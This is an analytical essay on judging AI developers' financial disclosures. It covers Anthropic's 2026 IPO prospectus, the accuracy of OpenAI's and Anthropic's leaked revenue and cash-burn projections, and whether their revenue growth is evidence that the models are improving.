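US law gives a company strong reasons to get its prospectus right. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, the day that Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue if the statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, or omitted a material fact that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Someone who paid $83 for a share worth $60 when the case begins can claim $23, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Damages per share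 can't exceed the offering price, so buyers in this sale could recover at most $81.3 billion.

Directors, the banks that sold the shares and the auditor can be liable too, but unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully. The auditor can be liable under Section 11 only for what it audited, which excludes the interim statements. Those statements contain $33.2 billion of the $38.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic has reported since it began selling commercially in 2023, so 87% of its reported revenue has yet to be fully audited. Cape Fear Advisors adds that an auditor doesn't have to name the items it found hardest to test until a newly listed company's first annual report.

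Companies face less legal risk over leaked presentations to private investors than over filings. An investor who sues over a presentation under the general rule against securities fraud has to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This is a good reason to trust a filed figure over a leaked one when the two conflict.

A 1995 law shields listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they give meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering. Courts offer some protection if specific warnings accompany a forecast. Most companies therefore leave numerical forecasts out of the prospectus, so the public learns of developers' projections mainly through leaks.

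The same liability encourages companies to be pessimistic in the text. Buyers sue when a share price falls after a company was too optimistic, but seldom because it was too pessimistic. Risk factors fill about 94 of the prospectus's more than 300 pages, according to Nolan. In that section, Anthropic warned that its losses would continue, shortly after its first quarterly operating profit. Such a warning is weak evidence of what managers expect, because including it costs almost nothing and leaving it out might cost billions.

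Companies about to list have the opposite incentive, to make their profits look good, and researchers disagree about how often they act on it. A company can raise its reported profit through accruals, the differences between profit and cash flow, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998) found that the quarter of newly listed companies with the most aggressive accruals had share returns about 20 percentage points lower over the next three years than the most conservative quarter. This suggests that investors had believed the profits and later changed their minds. *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings* (Ball and Shivakumar, 2008) found more conservative reporting among British companies before they listed, and argued that greater scrutiny improves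 the accounts.

Anthropic's figures don't fit the pattern of aggressive accounting. In the first nine months of 2026 its adjusted profit was about $4.1 billion, while Sacra puts its operating cash flow at $6.6 billion. A company inflating its profit through accruals would usually show less cash than profit. The comparison is crude, because interest on Anthropic's large cash holdings and advance payments from customers both add to cash flow but not to operating profit. The timing of the donation charge is also reassuring, because Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of it in the last full quarter before listing, which turned an operating profit into a loss.

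Private contracts can also give developers an incentive to raise revenue. Zinner reports that Google will provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more in financing if it meets certain conditions, including targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets. A developer at risk of missing such a target would have a reason to offer discounts or sign customers early, which would raise revenue even if its models hadn't improved.

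### Checking a developer against its investors and suppliers

Other companies' filings offer a check that the developer doesn't control. Microsoft, for example, records its share of OpenAI's results in its own accounts. It reported that OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Many readers divided that figure by the stake of about 27% that Microsoft held after OpenAI's reorganisation that October, and got a quarterly loss of $11.5 billion. Dividing by the 32.5% that Microsoft held before OpenAI's later funding rounds gives $9.5 billion. Both estimates of OpenAI's loss are too low, because the $3.1 billion is what remained after a tax benefit to Microsoft.

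The greater problem with this method is that it doesn't isolate OpenAI's operating loss. According to the audited accounts, that loss averaged $5.2 billion a quarter in 2025, while the net loss averaged $15.1 billion. The estimates from Microsoft's accounts lie between the two, so they probably overstated the operating loss by a factor of about two. In the next quarter Microsoft recorded a gain of $7.6 billion on OpenAI, largely because of the reorganisation, although OpenAI was still losing money.

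Amazon's filings are even less useful for estimating costs. Amazon recorded gains on its Anthropic shares of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to AllMind, about $50.5 billion in the second. The total of about $62.8 billion is similar to the $72.4 billion charged in Anthropic's accounts, but much of the resemblance is a coincidence. Amazon's gains were on preferred shares, which the company that issued them doesn't normally revalue, while Anthropic's charge was for convertible notes and similar instruments. Cape Fear Advisors nonetheless treats the gains as the counterpart of the charges. Amazon's filings do confirm the share price that investors paid in Anthropic's funding rounds.

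SpaceX's prospectus allows a better test because it gives the price of a specific contract. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, or $45 billion over three years, and either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's prospectus gives a much larger figure, up to $120.5 billion, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026.

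The filings are consistent despite the gap. Both describe terms running into 2029 and a 90-day notice period, which in Anthropic's version begins after a short fixed term. The leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave a maximum of $84.5 billion, so the total was rising as the company bought more. SpaceX's figure was out of date by the autumn, and anyone relying on it would have missed 60% of the monthly payment.

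SpaceX's price also helps explain Anthropic's third-quarter loss. At $1.25 billion a month, three months cost $3.75 billion, or 38% of Anthropic's compute expense for the quarter. If Anthropic paid the full price from July and counts the contract as part of its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, SpaceX accounts for three quarters of that amount. Most of the expensive capacity would then come from one contract that Anthropic can soon cancel, so the high cost might not last. SpaceX must now publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders can compare its sales with Anthropic's reported spending.

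Few of Anthropic's suppliers are this open about their dealings with it. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, mostly from investment funds that held its shares. Google includes its Anthropic contract in a total for all cloud customers, and the chip company Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for what its filing called "a customer". CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, announced a deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion but did not mention the deal in its filings.

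TeraWulf, a data-centre company, disclosed that it is leasing about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky to Anthropic for 20 years. A figure in megawatts avoids most of the accounting choices that affect revenue and profit, and it tracks the amount of computation more closely than a rental bill does. But the site will not begin operating until late 2027, so the lease is evidence of what Anthropic expects to need.

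## How accurate have the companies' own projections been?

The managers who project revenue and costs at OpenAI and Anthropic have seen models that the public has not. Their leaked projections might therefore be better evidence about AI than past results, but only if the projections are reasonably accurate.

### Revenue and users

Anthropic's best-documented projection is for the second quarter of 2026. It appears in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, along with a run-rate forecast for July. The Information's *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* gives a "base case" and an "optimistic case" for 2025, from around the start of that year. 3DTested, a less reliable source, reported a run-rate target for the end of 2026.

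eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* (2025) and The Decoder report OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2026. The company's known misses are mostly on shorter-range targets. ChatGPT fell short of its target for weekly users (Estrada, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, 2026). OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets early in 2026, after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses (Business Standard, *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns*, 2026). Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) reports the latest miss.

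| What the company projected | When | Forecast | Outcome | Source of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: revenue, 2025 | early 2025 | ≈ $12.7 billion | $13.07 billion | eMarketer |
| OpenAI: weekly users, end of 2025 | unknown | 1 billion | ≈ 900 million in February 2026 | Estrada |
| OpenAI: revenue, 2026 | February 2026 | $30 billion | ≈ $35 billion expected | The Decoder |
| OpenAI: run-rate, end of November 2026 | unknown | ≈ $62 billion | ≈ $50 billion | Forlini |
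| Anthropic: revenue, 2025 | early 2025 | $2 billion (base), $4 billion (optimistic) | $4.585 billion | The Information |
| Anthropic: run-rate, end of 2026 | 2025 | up to $26 billion | $65 billion by July | 3DTested |
| Anthropic: revenue, second quarter of 2026 | by 1 June 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | The Next Web |
| Anthropic: run-rate, end of July 2026 | by 1 June 2026 | over $50 billion | $65 billion | The Next Web |

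The $62 billion is calculated from Forlini's statement that OpenAI was about 20% below its internal expectations.

OpenAI will probably beat its February forecast for 2026 but miss its target for the last quarter. It took in about $22.4 billion in revenue in the first three quarters, so it needs about $12.6 billion more to reach the forecast $35 billion. A run-rate of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI would come very close even without further growth. The quarterly target was presumably more ambitious because OpenAI set it after sales had picked up.

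### Costs and cash use

OpenAI now expects a cash burn (cash spent minus cash taken in) of $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) and a later article on the same site give the earlier forecasts. The Information's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* covers gross margins.

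| What the company projected | When | Forecast | Outcome | Source of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cash burn, 2025 | early 2025 | ≈ $7 billion | $8 billion | The Decoder |
| OpenAI: cash burn, 2026 | early 2025 | ≈ $8 billion | ≈ $45 billion expected | The Decoder |
| OpenAI: cash burn, 2026 | September 2025 | $17 billion | ≈ $45 billion expected | The Decoder |
| OpenAI: cash burn, 2026 | February 2026 | $25 billion | ≈ $45 billion expected | The Decoder |
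| OpenAI: gross margin, 2025 | unknown | 46% | 33% | The Information |
| Anthropic: gross margin, 2025 | before December 2025 | 50% | ≈ 40%, by its own December estimate | The Information |
| Anthropic: operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | by 1 June 2026 | $559 million | $974 million | The Next Web |

OpenAI has underestimated its cash burn far more than its revenue. Even in spring 2026, the coming increase was hard to see in its accounts. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, a pace of less than $15 billion a year. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) expects a total of $45 billion for the year, which leaves about $41 billion for the remaining nine months. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to compute contracts and hardware development, including a consumer device and a custom AI chip, so some of the overspending had little to do with better models.

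The 80% overrun shrinks to about 4% when 2026 and 2027 are combined. In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, or $82 billion in total. It now expects to burn $45 billion and $40 billion, or $85 billion. Its revenue forecast for the two years has risen by $48 billion, so it plans to spend roughly $51 billion more and cover nearly all of the increase with sales.

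Between early 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI raised its expected cash burn for 2028 from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion. Yet all three forecasts had the company generating about $40 billion of cash in 2030. The 2030 figure is probably a goal that managers worked backwards from, since it barely moved while the forecasts for the years leading up to it got so much worse.

Anthropic's longer-range cash forecasts, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In summer 2025 it reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record*. But its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite an operating loss.

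In the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was only 6% above its projection, and its costs were 2.3% above the $10.34 billion that the projection implied. Because profit is a small difference between these two large amounts, these small errors made actual profit 74% higher than forecast.

### OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in 2028

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's plans with the growth of other large companies. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from $13 billion to roughly $100 billion in three years, increasing 2.3-fold in 2026, twofold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. Epoch found seven US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart took nine and Google took ten. Their median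 growth rate was 1.3-fold a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years.

Epoch found these companies largely by asking AI models and spot-checking the answers, so it may have missed some. The choice of thresholds also matters. Nvidia took eight years in total, but almost all of its growth came in two of them, when its revenue more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch found only two other companies whose revenue had doubled in a year from more than $10 billion, the drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere, and revenue at both then levelled off and fell. Epoch concluded that OpenAI would probably miss its projection, and said that even $50 billion in 2028 would be impressive.

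OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in revenue in 2028 looks much more plausible now. If OpenAI takes in $35 billion in 2026, its revenue will have grown 2.7-fold instead of 2.3-fold. It would need to grow about 1.7-fold in each of the next two years to meet the projection, which is slower than Nvidia grew from a similar size. The Information reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion by 2027. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, the two companies will reach that total in 2026.

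OpenAI has replaced its old plan with a more ambitious one that projects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times its 2026 revenue. Epoch found no company of that size that had tripled its revenue in a year. Starting from a run-rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow by about 11% a month throughout 2027 and would end the year with a run-rate of about $175 billion. According to Forlini, its run-rate had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November.

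### From one quarter to three years

Anthropic's accuracy in the second quarter of 2026 is little reason to trust its projections for 2028. Two of the quarter's three months were over by 1 June, although Anthropic had probably made its second-quarter projection some weeks earlier. Its reported annual run-rates were $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, or about $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion a month. An outsider who assumed that June would match May would have predicted $10.3 billion for the quarter, which was 11% below the actual revenue, compared with 6% below for Anthropic's own projection.

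Errors also compound over time. If a company underestimates its growth by 6% every quarter, its revenue after three years is twice the forecast. Random errors would partly cancel out, but an overcautious finance department makes the same error every quarter, and so does a forecast that leaves out products not yet invented. Accuracy can fall quickly for years further ahead. OpenAI's early 2025 forecast of its cash burn was about $1 billion too low for that year and $37 billion too low for the next.

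No known three-year projection by either company has come due, so outsiders can only look at how the companies revise their projections. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected about $200 billion of revenue in 2030. In February 2026, Ghaffary (2026) reported that it expected more than $280 billion. The forecast rose by 40% in about three months, so its margin of error is very wide.

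The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argued in Lauricella's interview *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic was probably on track to meet its 2028 projection, because its July run-rate was already a third of that figure. But Anthropic would still have to triple its sales in about two years, and Nolan reports that its quarterly growth had just fallen from 144% to 47%.

Research on other companies going public is of limited help in judging AI developers' projections. Because US prospectuses seldom contain numerical forecasts, researchers have mostly studied places where they are more common, such as Hong Kong and Australia. Those forecasts typically cover about a year, and companies are legally liable for them. A leaked five-year plan covers a longer period and was not published under that liability, so it is likely to be less accurate.

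### Which projections become public

Leaked projections are a selected sample. Companies show investors the scenarios that support a high valuation, worried employees tell reporters about missed targets, and editors prefer surprising numbers. Success is also why OpenAI and Anthropic get so much coverage. AI companies that made equally bold projections and failed are missing from the tables. The tables therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI developers beat their forecasts.

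Sources can also choose which forecast to compare a result with. In February 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (2026) that OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion had beaten a projection of $10 billion, and that its spending of $8 billion was under a target of $9 billion. The Decoder reported that revenue had beaten the company's forecast by only $100 million, so the $10 billion was probably an older or narrower projection. The spending target was recent. OpenAI had raised its 2025 spending forecast by about $1.5 billion in September, according to Reuters (2025), and the $8 billion it spent exceeded the earlier forecast. Both comparisons made OpenAI look good while it was seeking more than $100 billion from investors.

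A revenue projection can also be accurate in total despite large errors in its parts. SoftBank had promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products from 2025, according to The Information. It paid only $867 million that year, but OpenAI still met its revenue goal.

In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron reconstructed both companies' revenue from reported run-rates and found their earlier projections "fairly accurate", though he doubted the newer ones. His favourable view of the earlier projections carries some weight because he is a critic of both companies.

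### Why a company beats its forecast

A company can beat a revenue forecast because its models improved more than it expected, because customers adopted them faster, or because its managers set a cautious target. Comparing the forecast with the company's earlier growth helps show whether the target was cautious. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's revenue run-rate was growing 3.2-fold a year. At that pace, revenue of $13 billion in 2025 would have grown to about $42 billion in 2026. OpenAI forecast $30 billion and now expects $35 billion. That would beat its forecast by $5 billion but fall about 16% short of its earlier trend. Growth slowed less than managers had expected, which is little evidence that OpenAI's technology sped up.

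Caution is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's low projections. The company beat even its optimistic projection for 2025, and by July 2026 its run-rate was two and a half times the reported target for December. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic may have underestimated how good its models would become or how quickly programmers would start paying for them, and the revenue figures fit both explanations.

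A company can miss a target because its rivals have made progress. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 partly caused OpenAI's shortfall, and that Google's latest model was gaining users at the same time.

Projections for single products should be more informative than company totals. eMarketer reported that in September 2025 OpenAI cut its forecast for revenue from AI agents by $26 billion, even as it raised its total for the year. Its managers apparently expected agents to be less useful, or harder to sell, than they had previously thought. Within months, coding agents were driving the fastest growth in the industry, mostly at Anthropic. The lower forecast may still prove right about OpenAI's own sales, but its managers became more pessimistic about agents just before demand for them rose sharply, even though they had access to unreleased models.

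## Does fast revenue growth mean that the models are improving fast?

Coding agents raised AI revenue faster than the companies' own managers had forecast, and some observers conclude that the models must be improving just as fast. The figures they usually start from cover OpenAI and Anthropic together. In August 2026, You and Bye added up the two companies' run-rate revenue:

| Date | Combined run-rate revenue | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly rate |
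|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

The last rate extrapolates from part of a year. Revenue rose 3.5-fold in about seven and a half months, which would be 7.5-fold over twelve months at the same pace. But growth was already slowing. The total was about $55 billion at the end of March, according to You and Bye, so revenue nearly doubled in three months and then took more than four months to nearly double again.

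Growth has slowed further since. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, when OpenAI's was about $50 billion. The combined $130 billion means that revenue had grown at a yearly rate of about 2.8-fold since mid-August, slower than in 2024. This rate is uncertain, because an error of $10 billion in the October total would change it to 1.9-fold or 4-fold.

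People have been misled before by a few months of slower revenue growth. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might have slowed from tenfold a year to sevenfold, and that both companies expected slower growth in 2026. Anthropic's revenue run-rate then more than tripled in one quarter.

### Why Epoch adds the rivals together

A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic with the same budget raises Anthropic's revenue, but the two companies together earn no more than before. Such moves can make one company's growth very misleading. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI's revenue rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's more than doubled. The next quarter looked very different:

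| Growth on the previous quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 144% | 18% | 75% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 49% | 48% |

Revenue growth fell by two thirds at Anthropic but nearly tripled at OpenAI, so someone who followed only one company would have seen a trend that depended on which one they chose. The two companies' combined growth fell by about a third.

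Adding the two companies' revenue together doesn't remove the effect of every shift in market share. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* gives them 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, but that group leaves out giants such as Google. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the yearly revenue of the whole generative AI market in June, roughly twice what the two companies were earning then. Revenue from customers who switch from Google therefore still looks like growth. Accounting adds a smaller distortion, because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft. When a customer moves a $100 purchase from Microsoft to Anthropic, the combined total rises by about $80.

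### Customers, use and price

Revenue has three parts:

revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

Larch AI, the invented developer, would triple its revenue if it doubled its customers, each customer used three times as much, and the price halved. Its revenue would also triple if it tripled its customers and nothing else changed. Only the first case contains signs of a better or cheaper model.

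Anthropic's prospectus gives some information about the first two parts. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the year to September 2026, including more than 1,900 that spent over $1 million and about 250 that spent over $10 million. Sacra adds that the 11,900 provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230 each.

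Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the retention figure covers all customers over roughly the same period, customers from a year earlier provide about 70% of current revenue. In June, PitchBook guessed that retention was much lower, between 140% and 170%. At 170%, with the same twelvefold growth, those customers would have provided only about 14% of revenue.

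Retention of 900% can occur without the product getting much better, because most of the money comes from companies, and a company counts as one customer. If a bank gave Claude to 100 programmers last year and to 900 this year, its spending could rise ninefold without any programmer using it more. Much more of this diffusion within companies may be possible, since business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

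Data on a fixed group of people would be better evidence. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. These people work where the agents are made, so gradual adoption by outsiders can't explain the rise. They might be using better agents, learning to delegate more, or wasting more because they don't pay for their use.

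Revenue figures can hide progress when better models lower the price of a task. Anthropic's prospectus says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to buy about 67% more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue from that work level. An improvement of this kind lowers revenue at first, and raises it only if cheaper tasks attract enough extra use. Conversely, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes points out in the interview with Lauricella that customers are using more tokens per task, which brings in more money whether or not the results are better.

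### Coding agents after Claude Opus 4.5

If coding agents crossed a threshold with Opus 4.5 in late 2025, as You and Bye suggest, use per customer probably rose first. A company that pays by usage can switch to the new model on the day it comes out, and its programmers may hand over longer tasks within weeks. Since 79% of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, this extra work raises revenue almost immediately. Extra use by subscribers raises revenue only when they upgrade to a more expensive plan.

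New customers take longer, because a large company has to test the product, check its security and find a budget, which can take months. Price usually changes last, with the next version.

Anthropic's reported run-rates roughly fit this sequence:

| Period | Run-rate revenue | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 20% |
| January to March 2026 | $9 billion to about $30 billion | 49% |
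| April and May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 25% |
| June and July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 18% |
| August to October | $65 billion to $80 billion | 7% |

Growth jumped in the months after the release and then slowed, as it would if one large improvement in ability had opened a new market that gradually became saturated. Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic's total run-rate had risen by about $5 billion since December, so even if Claude Code had no revenue in December, it would explain only about half of the increase. Some of the rest probably came from other companies' coding tools that run on Claude.

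The table can't show that Opus 4.5 caused all of this. Anthropic released more models in 2026, and rivals catching up in the summer would have slowed its growth even if the market had not been filling up. Revenue is also limited evidence about current research, because the company's fastest growth came in early 2026 from a model it had finished training the previous year.

According to the prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, models released in the six months to September accounted for over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth. He may be right, but customers tend to move to the latest version even when it is only slightly better, especially if it costs no more. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that customers replace models quickly, but weaker evidence that they would have spent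 less without the new ones.

### Separating progress from diffusion

You and Bye distinguish revenue growth that comes from progress from growth that comes from diffusion. The first can last as long as the models keep improving, while the second slows after a few years because most of the people who want the product already have it. They argue that future growth depends on whether each new level of ability starts its own diffusion curve or demand for AI in general runs out.

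ChatGPT is an earlier example. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to $1 billion a year in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024.

A small example shows how the two sources combine. Suppose that an AI product could eventually earn $1,000 million a year, and that customers take up 10% of this in the first year, 30% in the second, then 60%, 90% and 100%. In the third year, its developer adds an ability that opens another market, worth $5,000 million, which fills at the same pace. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

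| Year | First ability | Second ability | Total revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | 300 | – | 300 | 3.0-fold |
| 3 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 | 3.7-fold |
| 4 | 900 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 2.2-fold |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.7-fold |

After the launch, the technology improved only once, in year 3. Revenue still tripled in year 2 and more than doubled in year 4. You and Bye write that the real companies' revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow.

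The most useful data for telling whether spending grew because the models improved or because customers had more time to adopt them would be spending by customers of equal tenure. An outsider could compare what customers who joined in early 2025 spent in their sixth month with what those who joined in early 2026 spent in theirs. Both groups would have had the same time to learn the product and spread it among their staff. Companies that adopt a technology late are usually less keen on it, so if the later group spent more, the product had probably improved. Growing general know-how would still affect the comparison, since a company that starts in 2026 can hire people who already know how to use coding agents. Anthropic's retention figure doesn't allow this comparison, because every customer in it has had another year to expand its use.

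Sales figures for each model would also help. Text from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as text from Sonnet 5.5. If Sonnet could do everything last year's best model did and a growing share of customers still chose Fable, they would be paying for new abilities, and diffusion alone would not explain the shift.

Diffusion is also gradual, so if weekly spending by existing customers jumped when a new model came out, the model would probably be the cause. The spending would have to be totaled across all the main developers, because a release can shift spending from one company to another. Quarterly accounts are too coarse for this test, since Anthropic often releases several models within a few months.

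### Six years to the size of the world economy

The most dramatic use of the revenue series is to extend it. You and Bye note that the two companies' revenue is already about a thousandth of the size of the world economy, and that at threefold growth a year it would match the whole of it in about six years:

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 6.3

They call this "very naively" done and say it isn't a reasonable forecast. Growth normally slows as a company gets bigger. In an online discussion of AI forecasts, Josh You quoted an analysis which found that fast-growing software companies' growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half every time their revenue doubles. The table applies both versions of that rule from the first year's end, in billions of dollars:

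| Years from August 2026 | Threefold every year | Growth rate falls by a third per doubling | Growth rate halves per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 1 | 315 | 315 | 315 |
| 2 | 945 | 650 | 525 |
| 3 | 2,840 | 1,090 | 735 |
| 4 | 8,510 | 1,650 | 945 |
| 5 | 25,500 | 2,310 | 1,155 |
| 6 | 76,500 | 3,060 | 1,365 |

In the last column, revenue rises by $210 billion every year, because 200% growth on $105 billion adds as many dollars as 100% growth on $210 billion. At that pace, revenue would take about 500 years to reach the size of today's world economy. If the growth rate instead fell by a third each time revenue doubled, it would take about 50 years.

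The rule has failed badly for OpenAI and Anthropic so far. Their combined revenue doubled more than five times between the start of 2024 and August 2026. Under the rule, their growth rate should have fallen to a tenth of its original level or less, but it rose. The slowdown since August could be the start of the usual pattern or another pause like the one at the end of 2025.

Revenue also can't be read directly as a share of the economy, because economic output counts only the value each business adds. When a software company buys Claude's answers from Anthropic and builds them into its product, adding up both companies' sales counts the answers twice. Although You and Bye leave the exact relationship aside, they reasonably say that a new industry earning more than $10 trillion a year would have dramatic effects however statisticians counted it.

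The calculation is still useful because it shows that present growth has little room to continue. Revenue has room for roughly six more triplings, so at one tripling a year, either growth slows a great deal within about six years or AI transforms the economy. Even in the slower columns, revenue passes $1 trillion a year within three to five years. Past growth is therefore decent evidence that AI will become one of the largest industries in the world, but much weaker evidence that it will take over most other industries.

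One company's revenue is hard to predict even a year ahead. Projecting forward any of the growth rates that Cape Fear Advisors measured from Anthropic's prospectus gave revenue of at least $193 billion for the following year, but assuming that the third quarter's slowdown would continue gave about $82 billion. The lower figure now looks unlikely, because Sacra's estimate for October was already close to it.

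### Who has the burden of proof?

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Stefan Schubert argues that revenue has changed the debate about when AI might match human abilities. Sceptics used to dismiss early dates as speculation. Now, he writes, a very long wait would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and people who expect such a slowdown should have to argue for it. He prefers revenue to most other evidence because interpreting it requires so little theory. He also thinks hype is a better explanation for share prices than for sales, since people who pay for AI and use it daily are unlikely to be wrong about its value.

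Some customers seem to have been wrong about whether AI was worth the money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. It also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the story is true, that mistake would have added $6 billion to Anthropic's run-rate. But companies can benefit from AI without cutting costs, for example by writing more software with the same staff. Anthropic's revenue also rose 47% in the quarter after the article appeared, so most customers evidently didn't decide they were wasting their money.

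Yarrow Bouchard replied to Schubert with the more basic objection that fast revenue growth fits an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products that never lead to human-level AI, just as well as it fits Schubert's view. Bouchard also argued that a past trend is not evidence about the future unless someone can explain what drives it, since an accelerating car, for example, will not eventually exceed the speed of light.

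Bouchard is right that the revenue curve contains no explanation, but You and Bye offer one. Better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models. Each link could weaken, and outsiders can check some of them. For example, the loop would be breaking if developers kept doubling their research budgets but customers stopped caring about new releases.

Schubert also makes the sceptics' task sound harder than it is. Almost every fast-growing company has eventually slowed down, so predicting that AI companies will too is not a bold claim. Predicting when they will slow down is harder, and the sceptics have done it poorly since 2024.

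Josh You took a position between the two. He wrote in May that Anthropic's growth was "strongly suggestive" of transformative AI arriving soon but did not prove it. He expected the growth to slow within about three months, and it did. He also said the growth had ruled out language models being merely another advance like the internet or the smartphone, whose leading companies together earn about $1 trillion a year. That claim was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic together earn only about an eighth of that amount.

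In another reply, Craig Green says that today's models could drive a great deal of economic growth once companies have enough computers and have reorganised their work, even if technical problems stall progress towards human-level AI. In that case, revenue could rise for years while the models barely changed.

### What the wage bill shows

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) looked at the level of the same companies' revenue instead of its growth, and drew the opposite lesson. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that AI earns little because the models lack important abilities, not because companies are slow to adopt it. Companies hire people all the time, although new employees are expensive to find and may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI worker should be easier to take on, because a company could copy one it had already vetted. He argued that if models were as capable as people, customers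 would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions, and he put AI developers' revenue four orders of magnitude below that.

The gap between AI revenue and knowledge workers' wages was smaller than Patel said, and it is closing quickly. Anthropic's prospectus puts the wages of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. The two companies' combined run-rate at the end of that year was $30 billion, so wages were about 1,300 times as large, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four. By the end of October 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 300. Patel and Schubert can both be right, since revenue can be tiny compared with wages and still be catching up fast.

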